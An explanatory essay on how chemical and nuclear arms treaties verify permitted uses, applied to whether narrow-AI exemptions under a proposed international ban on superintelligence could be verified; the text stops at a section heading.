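# How chemical and nuclear treaties verify permitted work, and whether exemptions from an AI ban could be verified the same way

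## Exemptions from an AI ban and the two treaty systems offered as a model

Several groups want governments to agree on an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their main fear is that nobody knows how to control such a system, and that building one could cause human extinction. The proposals usually still allow narrow AI, which is built for a limited task or field, such as reading X-rays, steering a car or searching for new drugs. A category of work that a ban leaves legal is called an exemption (some authors say "carve-out").

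Exemptions make an AI ban harder to verify. Suppose a treaty bans work towards superintelligence but permits medical AI, and a company in one country announces a large medical project. It would use the same chips as a company building a general-purpose system, in a similar building, with much of the same software. Both would produce a file of numbers that no outsider can interpret at a glance. Another government would need a way to confirm that the project is medical and stays medical.

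Governments have faced a similar problem for decades with chemicals and nuclear technology, which have both peaceful and military uses. Chlorine disinfects water but has also killed people as a weapon, and plants that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty both permit peaceful uses and provide for inspections to check them. Advocates of an AI ban regularly cite these treaties as models. No such AI treaty exists, so the comparison relies on draft agreements and research proposals for AI.

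### Weights, training and FLOP

A modern AI model consists of weights, which are numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine the model's output for any input. Anyone who copies the file containing the weights has the model, and nobody can recall the file once its owner has published it or a thief has taken it.

Training sets a model's weights. Computers repeatedly run the model on a vast amount of data, measure the error in its output, and adjust each weight slightly to reduce that error. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips.

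Inference is the use of a finished model. Someone types a question and the chips compute an answer without changing the model's weights. Training and inference can run on the same chips, which is a large part of why inspection is hard.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a smaller, more specialised dataset and with a small fraction of the original computation. It can turn a general model into a medical one or remove a restriction that the first developer put in.

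The computation used in training is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication, and 10^24 FLOP is a million billion billion of them. FLOP measures total computation. Draft treaties measure the speed of a set of chips in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, which does about 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in AI work.

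### The draft agreement of November 2025

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks the present course of AI development is likely to end in catastrophe, has published a detailed draft of a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles of treaty text with commentary. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and form its initial Executive Council. A new agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would track chips, review training runs and classify research day to day, and each council member could veto the agency's decisions.

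Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit AI by what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They use FLOP as a proxy instead because it can be counted.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Legal, with no report and no approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Legal after a report and written approval, with monitoring |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10^23 FLOP | Illegal |
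| Above 10^24 FLOP | Illegal, unless the agency grants an exemption |

A developer in the monitored band must report the run in advance and provide the training code, an estimate of the FLOP and supervised access to all the training data. American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve the run in writing before training starts, and either side may refuse. The code may use only techniques from a list the agency keeps. During the run, the agency can ask for copies of the model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. The separate limit of 10^23 FLOP exists because many strong models are already public, and governments cannot stop people from using them but might prevent substantial improvements to them.

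The ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP is low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models were already above the threshold. Scher and colleagues chose the figure partly as a buffer against better algorithms. They rely on an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold every year. If that continued, after a little over four years a run of 10^22 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one trained with 10^24 at the start, and the thresholds would mean very little. For this reason, the draft also restricts research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. This restriction is probably its most contentious part.

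To make the FLOP limits enforceable, the draft requires any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (around $500,000 of chips in 2025) to sit in a facility that the state has declared to the agency. States get 120 days to gather such clusters and submit a register of them, with locations and serial numbers where available. The 16-chip line follows from the training limits. Running at half their top speed in a faster, lower-precision format, sixteen H100s need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A small undeclared cluster could therefore reach the monitored range within days but would need years to reach the banned one. Scher and colleagues expect sites with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to locate, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and acknowledge that those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

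### What the draft leaves legal

Much AI stays legal under this scheme without special permission. Anyone may train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP. Existing models, including the versions of ChatGPT in service when the treaty starts, may keep running in monitored data centres. Article VIII permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as medical diagnostics, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, as long as it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities".

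Article IV(4) goes further by letting the agency exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety testing and anything else its head, the Director-General, judges safe. An exempt activity can receive a presumption of approval in the monitored band, and can also get permission to train above 10^24 FLOP with the agency overseeing the run.

That last permission is harder to verify. Under a FLOP limit, inspectors only have to establish how much computation went into a model, not what the model is for. Once the agency waives the limit, they must judge whether the run will really produce a driving system, and whether a driving system trained at that scale has also picked up more general abilities. Article IV(4) names the official who decides but gives no test for deciding, though Scher and colleagues leave much of the detail to annexes that would be written later, and they describe their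 own numbers as guesses.

A group of hospitals might want to train a diagnostic model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors could read the code and confirm that the data contain scans and patient records. But a model that writes reports and answers doctors' questions also needs a large body of ordinary text, and with enough of it the data would resemble those used to train a general chatbot. Someone would have to decide how much text to allow. Even if the agency approved the run, whoever held the finished weights could then fine-tune them with up to 10^22 FLOP without reporting it, since the draft monitors training only above that figure. The agency could perhaps close this gap by attaching conditions to the exemption, though the article does not specify any.

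Who grants an exemption also changed between versions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier text on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, required approval from two-thirds of a fifteen-member council, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. Under the November draft, either the United States or China can veto an exemption alone. Each government would then have leverage over the other's civilian industry, since a Chinese carmaker or an American hospital would need the other country's consent. This might make exemptions scarcer than Article VIII's encouraging language suggests.

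### How other proposals treat narrow AI

Other campaigners have been much less specific. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026), the founder of the nonprofit ControlAI, calls for a "trust but verify" regime comparable to the handling of nuclear deterrence, but does not say how the regime would treat narrow AI. He argues that governments could enforce a ban because one company in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, one Dutch company builds the machines that print them, and satellites can photograph the data centres. These facts would help governments find a data centre, but not tell whether a model inside it is a protein model or a chatbot.

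A public statement from late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, is shorter still. It calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be built safely and kept under control, and the public firmly supports building it. The statement leaves the boundary of the ban to whoever drafts the treaty.

Even a ban with no exemptions needs a line between permitted and banned work, because someone has to decide whether a given project counts as work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and nobody could safely test a model for that. Their treaty would therefore presume that any unauthorised development beyond its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer says about its purpose.

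### The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997 and has 193 parties, by the count in the notes to the *Tentative Draft*. Its agency is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague. The convention bans all members alike from developing, producing, acquiring, keeping, transferring or using chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any stocks they have. Toxic chemicals stay legal because industry depends on them. Whether one counts as a weapon depends mainly on the purpose for which someone holds it, a rule known as the general-purpose criterion.

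Members declare what their plants do with certain listed chemicals, and inspectors visit to check that the declarations are complete and accurate. According to the OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*, these routine visits are cooperative and the inspectors "do not adopt an investigative approach". Any member that suspects a violation can request a separate procedure, the challenge inspection, anywhere on another member's territory, declared or undeclared, and the other member may not refuse.

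The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties. Its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. Unlike the chemical convention, it has different rules for different states. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but may not hand them to anyone. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. All members may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes.

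The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does the checking. It was set up in 1957, more than a decade before the treaty. A member without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA inspection to have any nuclear material. The system covers more than 700 declared facilities and uses over 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals, according to figures Scher and colleagues quote. It has not stopped every country from getting nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside the treaty and built them, and North Korea joined, left and built them too.

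The AI draft borrows from both treaty systems. It follows the chemical convention in banning the end product for everyone and in allowing challenge inspections. Its chip monitoring follows the nuclear model, and Scher and colleagues call it "conceptually analogous to IAEA Safeguards." A state without nuclear weapons may hold uranium because inspectors confirm its peaceful use, and a state in the AI coalition could run AI chips on the same terms. States would also have a reason to join, since those outside the coalition would have trouble buying chips. OPCW and IAEA inspectors work for international agencies, but the draft gives American and Chinese inspectors a decisive role, which is closer to the missile treaties under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other.

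Scher and colleagues write that precedent "demonstrates that the plan can be effectuated, not that it will be effective". They also acknowledge a weakness in their analogy: it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, such as research that brings superintelligence closer. In August 2025 they thought existing models were too weak for this to matter much. That judgement now looks outdated. According to Miotti, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because it could carry out cyberattacks. Hacking is not AI research, but a treaty that lets existing models keep running would now have to deal with models that are dangerous to run.

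### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No treaty obliges any state to admit inspectors to its data centres, and the United States and China, which would have to lead one, are some way from negotiating it. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two sides expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi asked for coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump said that the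 United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of it. Inside the United States, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the end of September, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have since promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). An auditor hired by the company it audits is very different from a foreign inspector with the right to stop a training run. The incident channel does resemble an early step on the path to a treaty in MIRI's *Summary* of its draft, which places secure lines between American and Chinese officials well before any verifiable limit on training.

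## Defining a weapon by its purpose

An exemption for medical or driving software would make the legality of a training run depend on its purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked with a rule of this kind since 1997. Article II(1)(a), in the OPCW's online text, classes toxic chemicals and their precursors (the chemicals that react to form them) as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception holds only while "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A toxic chemical is one that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Article II(9) lists the permitted purposes:

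- industry, farming, research, medicine and "other peaceful purposes"
- protection against toxic chemicals, such as the testing of gas masks
- military uses that do not rely on poisoning anyone, such as toxic rocket fuel
- law enforcement, including riot control at home

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's general-purpose criterion, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is held for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A factory that makes polyurethane foam may hold phosgene, a lung poison used in the First World War, because the foam's ingredients are made from it. If the factory kept ten times as much as its production line could use, or loaded some into artillery shells, making foam would no longer justify the stock. Empty shells designed to release toxic chemicals also count as weapons, since the definition covers chemicals, munitions and equipment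 "together or separately".

### Why negotiators did not rely on a list

Diplomats first tried to control particular gases, without success. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a committee of experts concluded that governments could not restrict the manufacture of any given gas, because industry was using several of the war gases in growing amounts. According to The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a history on a disarmament blog, the committee also rejected limits based on the kind of gas or its effect on the body, and most members thought limits on quantity impractical. The committee wanted to ban the use of gas only against cities and other large groups of civilians. The diplomats overruled it and agreed to ban all use in war, but that treaty failed. The history attributes part of the trouble to confusion over whether the diplomats wanted to control use on the battlefield,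 stockpiles, or the capacity to produce.

Committees of the League of Nations worked on the problem for several more years. The criterion first appeared in full in a draft disarmament treaty at a conference that ran from 1932 to 1934. The biological convention of 1972 and the chemical convention of 1993 both use it.

The chemical convention contains lists of chemicals to direct declarations and inspections, but these lists "were never intended to be, and never could be, comprehensive", Pearson (2002) wrote in *Maximizing the Security Benefits from the First Review Conference*. His example was the novichoks, a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret. Britain accuses Russia of using one in a 2018 attack in England that led to the death of Dawn Sturgess, and repeated the charge in November 2026 in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st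 Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Novichoks were added to the lists only in 2020, so at the time of the attack they were chemical weapons solely because of the criterion.

Pearson argued that each member had to write the criterion into national law, or its territory could become a safe haven for people supplying terrorists. Five years after the convention took effect, many members had still not told the OPCW what laws they had passed.

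The Biological Weapons Convention uses a similar criterion but has no inspectors. It bans germs and toxins in types and quantities that no protective or other peaceful purpose can justify, but a member that suspects another can do little more than complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. Its stocks had no plausible peaceful purpose, so the definition covered them, but no foreign inspector had the right to look for them. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat, and Russia's president admitted the military origin only in 1992. Talks on an inspection system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

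### Chlorine in Syria

Chlorine is not on any of the convention's lists. Waterworks need it, and the chemical industry uses large amounts of it, for example to make PVC. It was also the gas used in the first large chemical attack of the First World War, in April 1915.

Syria joined the convention in 2013, and within a year OPCW investigators were collecting evidence of chlorine attacks on Syrian villages. In January 2023 an OPCW team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people. Members had already suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021.

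Dropping cylinders from a helicopter had nothing to do with treating water, so the criterion settled the legal question without an amendment to the treaty. But the evidence came from the attack itself. A month earlier, the same cylinders could have been legally stored at a waterworks, and an inspector could not have learned the air force's plans by counting them.

For a ban on superintelligence, evidence of that kind would come too late. Scher and colleagues write that a successful attempt to build one, by anyone, "cannot be allowed to happen even once". Chemical inspectors can learn from a violation and respond to it, but the AI draft is based on the assumption that nobody could do so after a superintelligence was built.

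### Riot control agents

The convention allows police to use tear gas but bans its use in war. It defines riot control agents, such as tear gas, as unlisted chemicals that rapidly cause irritation or disabling effects which disappear soon after exposure ends. Under Article I(5), members promise not to use such agents "as a method of warfare".

Some American officials read Article I(5) as the only restriction on tear gas, which would have let a state stockpile it in any form and quantity. Abram Chayes, Matthew Meselson and R. Justin Smith of Harvard disagreed in a statement printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Convention on Chemical Weapons* (1996). Tear gas temporarily incapacitates people, so it meets the definition of a toxic chemical, and the criterion applies to all toxic chemicals. They thought the drafters had added Article I(5) to close off the United States' longstanding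 argument that the 1925 ban on gas warfare did not cover tear gas.

They tested their reading on a stockpile of howitzer shells filled with tear gas. The shells have no industrial or medical use. Troops might need a few to practise fighting in gas masks, but not a stockpile. Any other military use seems to be gas warfare, and police do not use howitzers for riot control. The stockpile fits none of the four permitted purposes, so it is a chemical weapon even if its owner never fires a shell. The criterion works best in cases like this, where the form and number of the shells reveal their purpose.

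"Law enforcement" is harder to interpret because the convention does not define it. A government fighting a civil war could claim that its soldiers are only enforcing the law against the rebels. Chayes and his colleagues proposed that no act should count as law enforcement if it would otherwise be a method of warfare, and that a state may enforce its law only where international law gives it that power.

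The distinction is now at issue in the war in Ukraine. The OPCW (2024) reported in November 2024 that two laboratories had separately found the tear gas CS in a grenade from a trench and in the soil beside it. The OPCW (2025) confirmed CS on the front line again three months later. For a third report, inspectors collected grenade shells, soil, vegetation and drone remains. The samples again contained CS, but according to The Sun Malaysia the report blamed neither side.

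Police may legally hold CS, so the laboratory result could not show a violation without evidence that the CS was in a trench. Ukraine traced the supply chain to establish who was responsible. UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results* reports Ukraine's finding that a Russian state defence company mass-produces the grenades and delivers them to a military arsenal, which supplies units at the front. This is a types-and-quantities argument, since police forces do not get their tear gas from an arsenal that supplies front-line units. The finding comes from one side of the war, although the OPCW's staff confirmed that the investigation followed their standards. In Reuters' *Dozens of countries call on Russia*, 34 countries and the European Union demand an end to the practice. Russia's envoy calls the accusations groundless and accuses Ukraine of using toxic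 chemicals itself, according to TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*.

### Chemicals that act on the central nervous system

In October 2002 Russian special forces ended a hostage siege in a Moscow theatre by filling the building with an aerosol of drugs related to fentanyl, a powerful opioid painkiller. The aerosol killed more than 120 hostages. Rescuing hostages is law enforcement, and fentanyl is an ordinary hospital drug. Objections to such operations therefore have to be about the type of chemical and how police deliver it.

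The convention's members took up that question 19 years later. The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) declares aerosols of such drugs inconsistent with law enforcement. The OPCW's scientific advisers regard fentanyl as safe under controlled medical conditions but think it can have a very low safety margin in the air (OPCW, 2021). The aerosol spreads unevenly, people react differently, and police need it to work fast, so a dose that stops a gunman may kill a hostage. The advisers also concluded that these drugs are not riot control agents, because they do more than briefly irritate the senses as tear gas does.

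The decision covers only the use of aerosols in law enforcement, leaving medicine and research unaffected. It is explicitly based on the current state of science, which the advisers must keep under review. Chayes and his colleagues had gone further in 1996, when they argued that police may use a chemical for its toxicity only if it is a riot control agent, with an exception for court-ordered executions.

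According to the US government's *Condition 10(c) Report*, members adopted the decision by 85 votes to 10, partly in response to fears that Iran and Russia were developing such drugs for attack. The Russian envoy objected that the text names no chemicals, though about 10,000 such substances have uses in farming, medicine and elsewhere, TASS reported. A list would be clearer for chemical companies, but a list of 10,000 drugs would threaten the drugs' legal uses and miss any new drug, which is why the negotiators had avoided relying on lists.

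### Peaceful explosions and naval reactors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty permits peaceful use of nuclear energy without a test of type and quantity. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" of all members to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as they keep their promises not to spread or acquire weapons. The treaty does not limit how much uranium a member may hold or how far it may enrich it. Instead, IAEA inspections, known as safeguards, check that the material stays in peaceful use.

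Nuclear explosives are the exception to defining a weapon by its purpose. In the 1960s American and Soviet engineers hoped to dig canals and open up gas fields with nuclear explosions. The American programme, Project Plowshare, carried out 27 tests between 1961 and 1973, and the Soviet Union set off more than a hundred. Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised to share the benefits with states that had no nuclear weapons. But Article II forbids those states to make "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", because a device built for digging could also be used as a weapon. India, which had stayed outside the treaty, called its first test in 1974 a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits every nuclear explosion, whatever its purpose. It is not yet in force, but peaceful nuclear explosions were abandoned decades ago. Because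 the permitted and prohibited devices were the same, governments eventually stopped distinguishing them by purpose and banned the device itself.

Another exemption is still in force, and it suspends inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear explosives but not other military uses of nuclear energy, such as submarine reactors. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, therefore lets a state withdraw material from safeguards for a non-explosive military activity. The state must inform the IAEA, promise not to use the material in weapons, and agree with the agency on timing and reporting. The IAEA learns the quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards, and safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The agency has no power to approve the military activity and no right to classified knowledge of it.

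No state had used the clause by the end of 2025. Australia is likely to be the first. Under the AUKUS pact with the United States and Britain, it plans to buy American submarines, whose reactors run on weapons-grade uranium, in the 2030s and to build its own later. Brazil is developing a submarine reactor that would use its own low-enriched fuel. Its agreement with Argentina and the IAEA has a comparable clause, which provides for special procedures, and Brazil opened formal talks in 2022. Australia and Brazil were both still negotiating with the IAEA at the end of 2025.

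China objects that AUKUS would put weapons-grade uranium beyond the reach of inspectors in a country that has promised not to build a bomb. The three partners reply that Australia will receive the reactors as sealed units that need no refuelling, and that it has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. These measures would make diversion much harder, but the reassurance comes from the reactor's design and Australia's lack of enrichment and reprocessing plants, and the fuel's purpose adds little to it.

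An AI treaty would face the same pressure from armed forces. Scher and colleagues expect that armies and intelligence agencies may refuse any monitoring of their data centres, and that some of these centres would exceed the 16-chip limit for reasons unrelated to AI. Their Article VII gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and relies more on automated checks, but it keeps the chips under verification, which makes the draft stricter than nuclear law on this point.

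### From physical evidence to intent

The general-purpose criterion lets inspectors reason from something they can see to a government's intention, which they cannot. The argument has four premises:

1. The treaty enumerates the permitted purposes.
2. Each permitted purpose needs a characteristic type and quantity of material.
3. Inspectors can observe a departure from that type and quantity.
4. A departure that no permitted purpose explains is good evidence of a prohibited intention.

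If all four premises hold, inspectors can judge intent from physical evidence. They hold for the howitzer shells. The link between purpose and type fails for chlorine, because a waterworks and an air force can use the same cylinders. The premise about observation fails for submarine fuel, because inspectors lose sight of it.

No inspectorate has tried this inference on an AI model, but three kinds of model illustrate how well it might work. A protein-structure model predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. A medical language model answers clinical questions in ordinary sentences. A coding model writes and corrects software.

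The AI draft lists permitted activities in Articles IV(4) and VIII. Both lists are open-ended, as is the chemical treaty's, which includes "other peaceful purposes". But permitted and prohibited ends overlap more in AI. Chemists can improve a pesticide without making progress towards nerve gas for use on people, whereas a medical language model improves partly by getting better at reasoning and at understanding what people write, and a ban on superintelligence is meant to stop such general abilities from growing. The protein model avoids this problem because predicting shapes doesn't require understanding language. The coding model has the weakest case for exemption, because neither article mentions software, and Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before AI can automate AI research, which consists largely of writing code.

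The best reply is that treaty members can settle hard cases as they arise. Under the draft, a Research Controls division would answer questions about where the boundary lies, much as the chemical convention's members ruled on fentanyl aerosols. That ruling came 19 years after the Moscow siege, though, and AI changes faster than police tactics, so the division would need to answer in weeks.

Protein models have a recognisable type but no characteristic quantity. They learn from protein sequences and structures, and an inspector could see if someone added a million novels to the training data. But the computation used to train them varies widely. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 processor cores for about eleven days, which comes to less than 10^22 FLOP even if the chips ran at top speed. The company EvolutionaryScale reports using 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, over a hundred times as much, to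 train ESM3, which it announced in 2024. Under the draft, AlphaFold 2 would need no report and ESM3 would be illegal without an exemption, though both are protein models.

Google's Med-PaLM started from a general language model with 540 billion weights. Its developers adapted it to medicine by training a small set of additional numbers on examples from clinicians, without changing the original weights. An inspector who opened the file would find the general model and a small medical addition. A coding model can be recognised by the source code in its training data, but the code that teaches it to write payroll software also teaches it to write training software for AI.

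Treaty-makers could answer that members only need to agree on a quantity, even if it is arbitrary. Article II of the chemical convention sets a threshold of one tonne a year when it defines weapons factories. Scher and colleagues point out that arms treaties often use numerical caps to avoid disputes over wording, such as the 150-kiloton limit on underground tests that Washington and Moscow agreed in 1974. An AI treaty could set a separate FLOP cap for each exempt purpose and require each model's inputs and outputs to fit that purpose. This would work quite well for protein models. For the medical model, a cap low enough to prevent general ability might also prevent a useful product, and the members would have to accept that.

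During training, AI inspectors might see more than chemical inspectors do, since they would have the code, the data and copies of the model. If a developer permitted to train a protein model switched to training on conversations, the records should show it, provided they were complete.

Observing how a model is used is much harder after training. Someone can ask a hospital's model for help with a chip design, which is outside its medical purpose, without changing anything about the hardware. Even the request may look ordinary if it goes to a coding model, since a function that speeds up matrix multiplication is useful for both weather forecasting and AI. Exempt models could be restricted to monitored data centres that record every request. Scher and colleagues note that many AI companies already monitor requests for signs of weapons work, though they are unsure how comprehensive that monitoring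 is. Such monitoring also stops working once a copy of the weights leaves the data centre.

People stockpile howitzer shells deliberately, but a developer who intends to build a medical assistant may end up with a model that has dangerous general abilities. Scher and colleagues note a similar gap in the protocol on blinding lasers, which bans weapons "specifically designed" to blind people but does not stop anyone from making one accidentally. Their own Article I therefore also prohibits activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence).

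Under the chemical convention, a plant that produces a weapons chemical as an unavoidable by-product does not count as a weapons factory if the chemical makes up no more than 3 per cent of its output and the plant is open to inspection. Chemists can measure that share, but no comparable measurement exists for how much of a medical model's ability is general. Tests on unrelated subjects would give a rough idea, and a maximum score could be set, but the exemption would then depend on the model's abilities instead of the developer's intention.

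### The purpose wording of the draft agreement

The AI draft's presumption about unauthorised development, in Article II(2)(a), largely avoids the question of intent. A company that secretly trained a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could not defend itself by showing that the training data were X-rays. Governments took the same approach to nuclear explosives when they stopped asking what a particular explosion was for. The rule could be harsh on an honest developer whose run uses more computation than planned, but under Article IV a run found above the limits would stop and could then resume with the agency's approval.

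The presumption of a forbidden aim covers only development that is both unauthorised and over a limit in Article IV, so it offers little help with exemptions. It would not apply to an exempt run, which is authorised, or to a hospital that later retrains its model with less than 10^22 FLOP, which breaks no limit. Article I would still prohibit an attempt to build superintelligence "by any means", but other governments would have to prove it, perhaps with a whistleblower's documents. Conditions attached to each exemption could solve much of this problem if they counted all later training of the same model towards one total, and if a breach meant the loss of authorisation. Small amounts of retraining on undeclared chips would still be hard to find.

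Article VIII takes the opposite approach, classifying research by what it might lead to, but it states the test in two ways. Paragraph 1 leaves application-specific research unrestricted if it does not advance general cognitive capabilities "toward ASI levels". Paragraph 2 encourages such research on the same condition, but mentions no level. Suppose a team finds a way to make medical models slightly better at reasoning about any subject. Paragraph 1 seems to leave the work unrestricted, because a slight improvement is far from superintelligence. Paragraph 2 does not cover it, because the improvement is general. The drafters could fix the mismatch by using the same words in both paragraphs.

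A harder problem is that researchers often cannot know in advance whether a method will prove useful outside its field. In 2017 a team at Google introduced the transformer, a neural network design, and tested it mainly on translation. Because translation is a specific application, a reviewer applying paragraph 2 that year might well have encouraged the project. The transformer became the basis of nearly all modern chatbots, and Scher and colleagues use it as their example of how quickly an algorithm can raise capabilities.

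Under the draft, each state would set up a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries that turn out to be restricted, and the agency could move the boundary afterwards. That only works if the discovery is still secret when someone recognises its importance. A stricter version would make exempt researchers submit any new training method for review before publishing it, while leaving them free to publish results about diseases or proteins. This would target the part of narrow research most likely to spread, but it would subject many ordinary scientists to government review before they could publish new methods in journals.

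## Lists of chemicals and the thresholds that trigger inspection

The general-purpose criterion covers every toxic chemical, which is far more than any inspectorate could watch. The convention's drafters therefore added three lists, called schedules. Each member must declare certain work with the listed chemicals and let inspectors check it. The schedules determine what companies report and where inspectors go, but under the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", so a scheduled chemical can be legal and an unscheduled one illegal.

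### The three schedules and the unscheduled plants

A chemical's place on the lists depends mainly on how easily someone could turn it into a weapon and how much civilian industry uses it.

Schedule 1 lists chemicals that states have developed or used as weapons, their close chemical relatives, and precursors one step away from a finished agent. Most have little or no peaceful use. It includes sarin, VX and mustard gas, along with a few chemicals that have small civilian uses, such as nitrogen mustard, which was an early chemotherapy drug, and saxitoxin, a shellfish poison that laboratories need for testing seafood.

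Members may hold Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection. No member may hold more than one tonne in total or acquire more than one tonne in a year. Part VI of the treaty's Verification Annex, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, also limits where members can make them. Each country must do most of its production at a single small facility, with no reaction vessel larger than 100 litres. One other site may make up to 10 kg a year for protective work, and research or medical laboratories may make up to 10 kg a year each. By October 2025, 24 members had declared such facilities, and 21 of them met that month's deadline for declaring their plans for 2026, according to the OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production* (2025).

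Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Part A lists toxic chemicals, including BZ, a hallucinogen that the United States once stockpiled as a weapon, and PFIB, a poisonous by-product of making non-stick plastics. Part B lists precursors, including thiodiglycol, a solvent in some inks and textile dyes that is also a direct precursor of mustard gas.

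Schedule 3 lists dangerous chemicals that industry may use in bulk. It includes phosgene; hydrogen cyanide, which is used to make nylon and acrylic plastics; and triethanolamine, which is used in cosmetics and detergents but can also be used to make nitrogen mustard.

The treaty also requires declarations from plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic (carbon-based) chemicals. The US government wrote in the Federal Register (1999) that these declarations are meant to identify plants that could produce chemical weapons or their precursors. Reporting rules are stricter for chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. Nerve agents contain phosphorus, sarin also contains fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulfur, so a plant that already handles these elements is closer to being able to make a weapon.

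The thresholds in the table are for one site or plant in one year. The Schedule 2 thresholds come from Part VII of the Verification Annex, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. A blog post, *The verification regime applies to the disarmament, nonproliferation, and counterproliferation objectives*, gives the declaration thresholds for Schedule 3 and unscheduled chemicals. *Thresholds*, a page from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), gives the inspection thresholds.

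| Class | Example | Declare above | Inspectors may visit above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | Any amount at the main facility or protective site; 100 g at a research or medical laboratory | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2, part A, marked with an asterisk | BZ | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, rest of part A | PFIB | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
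| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled organic chemical with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Malathion, an insecticide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other unscheduled organic chemicals | Methanol | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

Plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives fall outside the unscheduled class. The Schedule 2 thresholds apply to anyone who produces, processes or consumes the chemical, but the Schedule 3 thresholds apply only to producers. A shampoo factory that buys 500 tonnes of triethanolamine therefore does not have to declare its plant. Tracking every buyer of a bulk chemical would take far more inspectors, and the negotiators accepted that much of the material would go untracked once it was sold.

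### A plant that makes an ink solvent

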